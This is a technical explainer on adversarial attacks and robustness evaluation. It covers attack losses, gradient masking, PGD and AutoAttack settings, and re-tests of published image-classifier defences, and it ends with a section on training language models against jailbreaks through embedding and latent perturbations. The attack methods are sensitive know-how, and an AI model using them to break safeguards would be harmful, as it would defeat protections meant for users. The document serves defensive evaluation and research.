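$$\text{Margin}=-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i$$

Its coefficients are −1 for the correct class, +1 for the highest-scoring wrong class and 0 for the rest. The loss is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake.

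Croce and Hein divide the margin by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three highest scores in order. While the network is still right, z₍₁₎ is the correct score, and the coefficients for the top three classes are

$$-\frac{z_{(2)}-z_{(3)}}{(z_{(1)}-z_{(3)})^2},\qquad \frac{1}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},\qquad -\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{(z_{(1)}-z_{(3)})^2}$$

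The attack lowers the correct score, raises the runner-up and lowers the third score.

TRADES, a training method from 2019, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities p on the altered image have moved from the probabilities q on the clean one:

$$\text{KL}=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{KL}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-q_i$$

This attack pushes each score further in the direction its probability has already moved, and it never uses the correct label. At the clean image, p equals q and every coefficient is zero, so the attack needs a random start.

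### A very confident network

Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 2, 0.5 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all its scores by 10 or 100 changes no classification but makes the network far more confident:

| Scores | Cross-entropy coefficients | Margin coefficients | DLR coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 0) | (−0.264, 0.164, 0.100) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−0.125, 0.5, −0.375) |
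| (20, 5, 0) | (−3.1 × 10⁻⁷, 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁹) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−0.0125, 0.05, −0.0375) |
| (200, 50, 0) | (0, 0, 0) after rounding | (−1, 1, 0) | (−0.00125, 0.005, −0.00375) |

The DLR coefficients shrink tenfold from row to row, but the gradients of the scores grow tenfold, so the input gradient stays the same. For cross-entropy, the first tenfold increase in the scores shrinks the coefficients by a factor of almost a million.

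A sign step hides this shrinkage because it ignores the gradient's size. Scaling the cross-entropy coefficients so that the first is −1 gives about (−1, 0.62, 0.38) in the first row and (−1, 0.99, 0.01) in the second, which is almost the margin attack. In exact arithmetic, greater confidence therefore turns a sign attack on cross-entropy into a margin attack. *MMA Training* (2018) similarly points out that PGD finds the same perturbation with cross-entropy as with a soft margin, which takes all wrong classes into account, because PGD uses only the gradient's direction. An attack that took raw gradient steps of a fixed scale would barely move.

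In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens when the correct score leads by more than about 17. The correct class's coefficient is then zero, so the attack still raises the wrong scores but stops lowering the correct one. At a lead of about 100, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero too. The whole gradient is then zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack stays where it started.

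Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, after dividing the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the input gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack work, although it didn't change the network's decisions.

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also found that accuracy under PGD changed clearly as the logits were scaled by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Very small logits cause a different problem because they make the probabilities almost equal, so the attack raises all the wrong scores together instead of concentrating on the most promising one.

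The training loss can also create this kind of masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined GAIRAT, which weights some training images more than others in the cross-entropy. The reweighting produced subtle gradient masking that was hard to detect without rescaling the logits. Saturation should matter less in ordinary adversarial training, because a network that misclassifies about half of its altered images will seldom have a lead of 17 on them.

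### When the highest cross-entropy is not a mistake

Cross-entropy can also mislead an attack on a network that isn't confident. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that an attacker wants a misclassification, which a higher cross-entropy doesn't guarantee.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss an image that the network misclassifies. Suppose the attack can reach two images on a ten-class network. On the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classification is right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. On the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51. The classification is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71, so the attack would choose the first image.

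Robey and colleagues also construct a complete case. A linear classifier takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The clean input is (0, −1), with scores (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. Under an L2 budget of 0.8, the best points for the two losses are:

| Loss to maximise | Altered input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.20) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.97 | −0.20 |
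| Margin | (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Changing x₁ raises one wrong score and lowers the other by the same amount. At the clean input, these two effects cancel in the cross-entropy, so its maximum is at a point where only the correct score has changed. The margin attack uses part of its perturbation budget to raise one wrong score, which then exceeds the correct one.

This failure depends on the network's low confidence (it gives the clean input's correct class a probability of only 0.58). Doubling every score leaves the classifications unchanged but moves the point of highest cross-entropy to near (0.48, −0.36), which the network misclassifies. A gradient search would still need a little noise to find that point, because without noise it would keep moving straight ahead.

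When cross-entropy is used both to find the attack and to train the weights, Mądry and colleagues' guarantee of robustness still holds for any image whose highest cross-entropy within the budget is below 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability above one half for every allowed perturbation. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that this use of cross-entropy voids all guarantees of robustness. However, the guarantee is of little use for images with a higher worst-case loss, which are common on CIFAR-10.

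The choice of loss also changes which classifier is best. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could reach. The optimal classifier under cross-entropy uses a softmax, which gives every class some probability, while the formula for the ordinary error rate can give a class zero probability.

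### Training on margin attacks

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to let the attack maximise the margin while the weights still minimise cross-entropy. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

1. Make a separate randomly started copy of the image for each wrong class.
2. On each copy, raise the score of its wrong class minus the correct score, using a standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop.
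3. After each step, project the copy onto the budget and the valid pixel range.
4. When the steps are finished, keep the copy with the largest margin.

They prove that if the largest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed changes is positive, the change that attains it produces an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists. The proof covers any network but assumes the search finds the true maximum, which gradient steps can't guarantee.

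They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested each with FGSM, PGD-10, PGD-40, BETA and Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
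| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps, BETA gains 0.7 points at the best checkpoint and 4.7 at the last. It therefore helps mainly by preventing robustness from declining late in training, and early stopping already gives PGD most of that benefit. Robey and colleagues take the result as evidence that maximizing cross-entropy in the attack causes robust overfitting.

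The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because BETA also searches separately for each wrong class. On CIFAR-10, it therefore computes about nine times as many gradients per step. This broader search could explain some or all of the improvement. A better control would run PGD on cross-entropy from nine random starts and keep the most harmful result.

Gowal and colleagues also varied the attack loss in training and found that margin attacks can lead to gradient masking. A loss that finds mistakes well in a finished network may therefore be a poor choice for training, because the network can adapt to the attack. BETA's results are mixed on this point. The network trained with 10 steps scores 45.2% under PGD-40, less than a point above its lowest score, but the network trained with 20 steps scores 49.2%, almost 4 points above its lowest.

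Gowal and colleagues also include KL divergence in their comparison of attack losses. For most images, KL and cross-entropy should give similar attacks. If the clean probabilities are (0.74, 0.16, 0.10) and the altered ones are (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the KL coefficients are about (−0.24, 0.14, 0.10), which is nearly proportional to the cross-entropy coefficients of (−0.50, 0.30, 0.20).

When the network is already wrong, the two attacks can push the correct class's probability in opposite directions. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.20 and a wrong class 0.70, and the random start changes these to 0.22 and 0.68. The KL attack then raises the correct class's probability further, because moving further from the original output increases its loss, while the cross-entropy attack lowers it.

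### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack avoids the saturation problem at the start. Lowering the cross-entropy for a wrong class t gives class t a coefficient of 1 − p_t and every other class a coefficient of −pᵢ. With scores (20, 5, 0) and the second class as the target, the coefficients are almost exactly (−1, 1, 0), the same as for the margin. They shrink only once the network is confident in the target, after the attack has already succeeded.

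The disadvantage of targeted attacks is that someone must choose the target class. The attack may fail to reach a distant class within the budget even when it could reach a nearby one. BETA avoids the choice by trying every wrong class, which is practical with ten classes but would take 999 searches per image on ImageNet.

Croce and Hein's targeted DLR loss replaces the best wrong score with that of the target and changes the denominator:

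$$\text{Targeted DLR}=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\bigr)}$$

The denominator uses the average of the third and fourth scores because, with the third score alone, the loss would be constant at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class, and its gradient would be zero.

### Methods that also change the training loss

TRADES changes both losses. Its attack maximises the KL divergence, and its weights minimise

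$$\text{CE}(\text{clean image})+\beta\cdot\text{KL}(\text{clean and altered outputs})$$

A larger β favours stable outputs over accuracy on clean images. Gowal and colleagues compared TRADES with ordinary ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also tested MART, a related method that treats images the network gets wrong differently from those it gets right. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

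| Training method | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.9% / 50.8% | 90.9% / 58.4% |
| TRADES | 82.7% / 51.9% | 88.4% / 59.5% |
| MART | 80.5% / 51.9% | 90.5% / 58.3% |

TRADES gains about 1 point of robust accuracy and loses 2 or more points of clean accuracy. In Robey and colleagues' smaller network, TRADES gained no robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, where its lowest score was 43.3% against 43.6% for PGD. Neither experiment shows what the KL attack contributes, because TRADES also changes the training loss.

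MART is another example of masking. One large network that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART had 71.1% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 60.6% under their stronger attacks.

*The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022) points out that when the network misclassifies the clean image, the KL term trains it to repeat the mistake by matching its output on the altered image to its output on the clean one. In TRADES, the cross-entropy on the clean image counteracts this, but a large β can outweigh it.

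Guided adversarial training applies a similar idea to one-step attacks. Its attack raises the cross-entropy plus the squared distance between the model's outputs on the clean and altered inputs, and training penalises the same distance. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it reached 85.1% clean accuracy and 49.2% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.6% and 47.8% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-100, it scored 22.1% under AutoAttack, almost 3 points below N-FGSM.

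A method can also change the training loss but not the attack loss. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, noticed that a network's logits on FGSM and PGD examples stay close until catastrophic overfitting begins, then separate quickly. They added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits. To save time, they computed it for one image per batch, using three PGD steps. The network reached 46% accuracy under 50-step PGD, about the same as Wong and colleagues' random-start recipe at its best. In Xie and colleagues' long training run, the random-start recipe collapsed around epoch 180, while their method stayed stable.

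### Label leaking

Label leaking, which Mądry and colleagues blamed for the failure of FGSM training, can affect one-step attacks on cross-entropy, the margin or DLR, since all three losses use the correct label. For a linear classifier with two classes, for example, the FGSM perturbation is −ε · sign(w) for every image of one class and +ε · sign(w) for every image of the other, where w is the classifier's weight vector, so the perturbation alone is enough to identify the label.

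A linear classifier can't exploit the pattern the attack adds, because the pattern always lowers its score for the correct class. A deep network can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of the correct class, and then the attack helps it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio named this effect label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), after networks trained on FGSM examples classified them more accurately than clean images. They recommended one-step attacks that don't use the true label, and instead use the network's own prediction or target the class it considers least likely.

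If the attack's loss uses the network's prediction instead of the true label, the perturbation adds no new information about the true label, so the network can't use it to become more accurate than it is on clean images. But the network could still defeat the training attack by recovering its own prediction from the perturbation, so a collapse is still possible.

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) divides a one-step adversarial example into information about the image and "self-information" that the attack embeds in the perturbation. The paper uses the term "self-fitting" for when the network learns this self-information.

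*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, the 2025 paper that introduced LIET, tested whether this information carries over from one image to another. Using collapsed FGSM-trained networks, it computed the perturbation for a plain grey image and a chosen label, then added that perturbation to other images. At a budget of 16/255, the networks classified about 44% of the altered images as the chosen class, compared with 10% expected by chance, though the standard deviation between runs was 27 points. At 8/255, the classification rate was 10.5%, so the label hardly transferred.

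LIET uses these grey-image perturbations to disrupt the leak:

1. Every 10 or 20 batches, compute an FGSM perturbation of a grey image for each class.
2. Replace a random part of each perturbation with noise.
3. For each training batch, add the perturbation for each image's correct class or subtract it, with equal probability.
4. Compute the sign of the cross-entropy gradient at the shifted image, and apply the resulting step to the original image.
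5. Train on the altered image with label smoothing and a penalty on the difference between the clean and altered outputs.

The attack still climbs cross-entropy for the true label. What changes is the point where it computes the gradient, along with the training loss. The paper reports that ablations support the method, and its comparisons at a budget of 16/255 suggest which parts matter. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

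| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 91.8% | 0.1% |
| Guided adversarial training | 65.0% | 3.1% |
| N-FGSM | 63.1% | 22.5% |
| PGD, weight averaging | 71.1% | 25.1% |
| LIET | 52.7% | 25.2% |

NuAT and guided adversarial training use a similar output penalty, yet both lost nearly all their robustness. The penalty alone therefore does not prevent the collapse at this budget, but LIET's shifted starting points or label smoothing may. At 8/255, where the grey-image perturbations carried almost no label information, NuAT and LIET both scored 50.0%. LIET stays robust at the larger budget, but its clean accuracy is 18 points below that of PGD with weight averaging.

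## How attack settings change measured robustness

Every robust accuracy quoted so far depends on the step size, norm and loss of the test attack. A badly chosen test attack makes a network look more robust than it is. In Pan's experiments, for example, a collapsed network scored 86% under three short PGD steps.

### Step-size sweeps on fixed networks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, looked for good PGD settings by attacking six fixed networks, three trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. They tried six step sizes, from the full perturbation budget ε down to ε/75. For each, they ran 150 steps and kept the best of ten random starts. On average, attacks were strongest with steps of ε/10 under L-infinity, ε/4 under L2 and ε/2 under L1.

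Even with the smallest step size, ε/75, the attack can cross the whole allowed region, since its 150 steps add up to 2ε. The differences therefore come from how well the attack searches the region at each step size.

No step size helps if the loss gives no useful gradient. Pang and colleagues reported 31.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss and no adversarial training. When Croce and Hein attacked it with PGD on cross-entropy, accuracy was 90.2% with steps of either ε/10 or ε/2. Dividing the logits by a million restored the gradient, and accuracy fell to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2.

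An attacker can also randomize the step size. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) multiplies each entry of the gradient's sign by its own random length, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2a at every step. The average length is a, and the attack takes the same amount of computation as PGD with a fixed step of a. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 20 random steps lowered accuracy to 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for 20 fixed steps. Ten restarts of the fixed-step attack lowered it to 45.21%, but took up to ten times as much computation.

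With 100 steps, the advantage of random lengths on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.09 points. Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning the fixed step made ordinary PGD stronger, so some of the gain at 20 steps probably reflects a poorly chosen baseline. The MNIST results are more convincing, because random steps did better at every average length tested, and 100 random steps gave 91.68% while 500 fixed steps gave 91.91%.

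### When PGD looked weaker than FGSM

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found that PGD did less damage than FGSM to a small neural network that detects cyberattacks in internet traffic records. They rescaled every input feature to a standard deviation of 1 and tested L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over that range, so a lower index means a stronger attack.

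To investigate, they repeated the ten-step PGD attack with five step sizes:

| Attack | Greatest possible movement | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

The original PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. At every budget above 0.1, only FGSM could reach the budget's boundary. PGD became the stronger attack once its ten steps could cover the full 0.3.

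Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame repeated projection at small budgets. They state that ten steps of 0.01 cover a budget of 0.30, but those steps total only 0.10. They also consider the problem specific to rescaled tabular data, but the same shortfall would occur with images. Their recommended step, the budget divided by the number of steps, reaches the boundary only if a feature moves in the same direction every time. A step at least twice as long leaves room for changes of direction.

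### How APGD sets its own step

Auto-PGD, or APGD, adjusts the step size during the attack. Croce and Hein designed it for AutoAttack, and the user chooses only the number of iterations. Under L-infinity it works as follows:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one limit to the other.
2. Take a sign step and project the result. Then combine 75% of this move with 25% of the previous one, and project again.
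3. Keep a record of the highest loss so far and the image that produced it.
4. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if progress has stalled.
5. After halving, return to the best image found so far and continue from there.

With P for projection, the update in step 2 is

$$z_{k+1}=P\bigl(x_k+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\bigr)$$

$$x_{k+1}=P\bigl(x_k+0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\bigr)$$

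In a run of 100 iterations, APGD has checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, which at the first checkpoint means fewer than 17 of the 22 moves. It also halves the step if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since.

Long early steps explore the allowed region, and shorter later steps refine the best point found. The checkpoints scale with the number of iterations, so a longer run explores for longer. Croce and Hein found that the loss in longer runs rises more slowly but ends higher. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations, so using many iterations doesn't by itself make a test strong.

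To measure the benefit, they attacked 43 L-infinity models with APGD and with six fixed-step versions of PGD. The fixed-step version that most often did best used momentum, as APGD does, and steps of ε/4. The table shows average robust accuracy:

| Attack loss | PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

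For these models, adapting the step lowers average measured robustness by 1 to 2 points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowers it by 4 to 5.5 points. APGD was weaker than a fixed-step attack mainly on models with masked gradients, where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best.

### The other attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs APGD twice, once on cross-entropy and once on the targeted DLR loss. The targeted run tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes as targets. Its other two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, search differently.

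FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. It treats the nearby decision boundary as flat and estimates the distance to it as the score difference divided by the dual norm of its gradient. It then moves towards the boundary while pulling the image back towards the original. Whenever it finds a misclassified image, it shortens the perturbation by 10% and continues from there. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't affect it.

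FAB can find adversarial examples that even a tuned PGD attack misses. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, using L2 perturbations of size up to 2. PGD reduced accuracy to 57.8% with 100 random starts, while FAB reduced it to 1.8% with ten.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it makes the network's scores worse. Rajhans and Khawarev tested it on phishing website detection with XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees. XGBoost's output changes only in jumps, so an attack that estimated the gradient from small input changes found almost no slope and left the robustness index at 0.980, while Square Attack lowered it to 0.362.

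The four attacks can give very different results for the same network. One CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues had 40.0% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, 32.3% under APGD with targeted DLR and 20.4% under Square Attack, while FAB found no adversarial examples. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% originally reported.

### Re-tests of published defences

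Before AutoAttack, researchers usually had to design a test for each defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Its attacks fully defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh.

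The attacks worked around defences that made the gradient unreliable. If a defence cleaned the image with a function that has no useful derivative, the attack ran the function normally on the forward pass and treated it as the identity on the backward pass. If a defence was random, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. These attacks reduced four defences to 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, one of the two defences that did not rely on unreliable gradients, kept 47% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

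Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient attack is failing:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one.
- An attack without gradients does more damage than one with them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy.
- Accuracy stays above zero even with no limit on the perturbation.

The first sign appeared in the traffic-detection experiment, although there it was caused by the attack's short reach, not a masked gradient. The fourth appears in Croce and Hein's PGD results for a CIFAR-10 network trained under L-infinity. As the L1 budget rose from 12.5 to 20, accuracy fell only from 33.9% to 32.8% under PGD, but from 8.7% to 1.3% under FAB.

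Attack settings alone can produce a false result, even without a special defence mechanism. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. It reported that accuracy under PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9% when each pair was a clean image and its altered copy. It also proposed methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples, including clean logit pairing, which uses pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

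Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with the cheaper methods and searched over PGD settings. These are their MNIST results at an L-infinity budget of 0.3:

| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.2 | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
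| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The second attack changes both the number and the size of the steps, so the table doesn't show the effect of each alone. The restarts are a separate change, and they matter most for the two methods that need less compute. Plots of the loss around images showed many local peaks for networks trained with those methods, so most starting points didn't lead the attack to a useful adversarial example.

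A weak attack can also produce the wrong ranking of defences. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, logit squeezing scored 27.0% and PGD training 16.0% under ten steps of 2/255. With 400 steps of 4/255 and 100 restarts, logit squeezing fell to 1.7% and PGD training to 6.7%.

Networks trained by pairing clean images with their altered copies were more robust in some of these tests, but not all. The accuracy of one such network, which Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under the strongest attack.

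Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one. It fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in the original test, which had used 200 steps from each of 180 starting points.

The table compares several CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Wang and Zhang's 2019 defence is one of those that lost more than 30 points.

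| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| Wong and colleagues | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 46.2% | 43.7% | 41.6% | 41.5% |
| *MMA Training* | 47.2% | 50.1% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |

The three standard methods at the top lose 3 to 5 points, so their robustness is real but slightly overstated. Even corrections this small can change how methods compare. Free training, from Shafahi and colleagues, matched Wong and colleagues' one-step method in the original reports but is almost 2 points behind it under AutoAttack. In the last two rows, attacks using cross-entropy miss most of the weakness, even with APGD's automatic step sizes, while attacks using the targeted DLR loss find it.

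AutoAttack is still in regular use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and credits its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and Talluri cites a later method, the margin decomposition attack, that beat it on 16 of 20 defences.

### Minimum-norm attacks and whole robustness curves

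AutoAttack measures accuracy at one perturbation budget, ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead estimate the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image. Robust accuracy at any ε is then the fraction of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε, so a single set of attacks gives robust accuracy at every budget.

One of their attacks adapts APGD to this task. It uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and takes that estimate as its first budget. It then shrinks the budget towards the smallest perturbation found so far after each success and expands it after each failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the budget, and the attack keeps APGD's checkpoints and step-size halving.

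Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks, using 17 robust networks to decide how much computation each attack should get. They then tested the combination on 13 other networks from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table compares it with AutoAttack at the standard budgets, allowing 12,000 forward and backward passes per image:

| Threat norm | Networks where it matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
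|---|---|---|
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack therefore remains slightly stronger under L-infinity, using at most about 6,700 passes per image on these networks. Its L2 scores are least reliable for networks trained under a different norm. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained only under L2, AutoAttack and the new combination agree to within 0.1 points. On networks trained under L-infinity, the new combination often finds more adversarial examples, and it lowers one ImageNet network's measured robustness from 20.3% to 15.5%.

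Changing the budget also changes how networks rank. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places as the budget varied. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places, though Scionis and colleagues found only one pair that swapped order above the standard budget.

More computation can only lower an estimated curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence after 4,000 passes if its curve is already below an established defence's curve at 12,000. The new defence's curve would also be lower if both were tested with 12,000 passes, but this doesn't prove that it is less robust, because a stronger attack could lower the established defence's curve too. The combined attacks all use gradients, so they can overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients.

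### Reading a robustness claim

"52% robust accuracy under PGD-20" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. A complete claim gives these details:

- **Norm and budget.** Results at several budgets are better than one. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so a classifier that still does better than chance has faced a failing attack.
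- **Steps and step size.** Their product should be at least the budget, or twice the budget if the attack starts at a random point. The 20 steps of a PGD-20 attack could cover 40/255 or only 5/255.
- **Restarts.** If doubling the steps or restarts still lowers accuracy noticeably, the search has not converged and the true figure is lower.
- **Loss.** A test that uses only cross-entropy needs support from a margin or DLR attack, preferably one that targets several wrong classes.
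- **Attack.** AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum for an ordinary image classifier. A defence that adds randomness or processes the image first also needs an attack designed for it.

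## Experiments on language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens have no numerical scale, so an attack cannot change one by a small amount, as it can a pixel value. To change the text itself, an attack has to try replacement tokens and keep those that raise its loss, which takes much more computation than a gradient step. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the fastest gradient-based attacks on text take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, one pass through their 19,157 training examples would take about 320 GPU-hours.

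The usual solution is to attack the embeddings, which are the vectors that a language model's first layer substitutes for the tokens. Every calculation after that layer has a gradient, so PGD can perturb the embeddings without changing the words.

### From text classifiers to chatbots

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow trained small text classifiers on perturbed word embeddings. Two later methods, FreeLB and SMART, applied the idea to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. According to *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026), all this work aimed mainly to improve accuracy on new data.

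Work on chatbots has a different aim, which is to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues trained chatbots on embedding perturbations, a method now called continuous adversarial training. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), it considerably improved robustness to text attacks and was orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier approaches. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write its objective as

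$$\min_\theta\left\{-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right\}$$

In the first term, E(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request, y is a harmful answer and ỹ is a safe one. The perturbation δ* makes the harmful answer as likely as possible while changing each token's embedding by at most ε in L2. Training then adjusts the weights to favor the safe answer despite this targeted attack. The second term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. Here α is the weight on the harmful requests, not a step size.

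Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations partway through the network instead. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) gives the altered calculation as

$$f_{l+1\to L}\bigl(f_{1\to l}(g(x))+\delta(x)\bigr),\qquad \|\delta(x)\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

where g looks up the embeddings, the first l layers process them, and the remaining layers receive the perturbed result. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested this on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

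### A recipe for GPT-2

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used embedding attacks to study whether robust models have simpler internal mechanisms. The experiments continued the training of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web text. For each small batch, the attack works as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings and calculate their average L2 length.
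2. Set the radius ε to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of that average.
3. Start each token's perturbation at a random point in an L2 ball of radius ε.
4. Compute the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to every embedding, and scale each token's gradient to length 1.
5. Move each token's perturbation by ε/4 in the direction of its scaled gradient.
6. If a perturbation is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.
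7. Repeat from step 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.

The attack leaves out GPT-2's end-of-text token. The attack's ten steps total 2.5ε, so a perturbation can cross the whole ball from any starting point.

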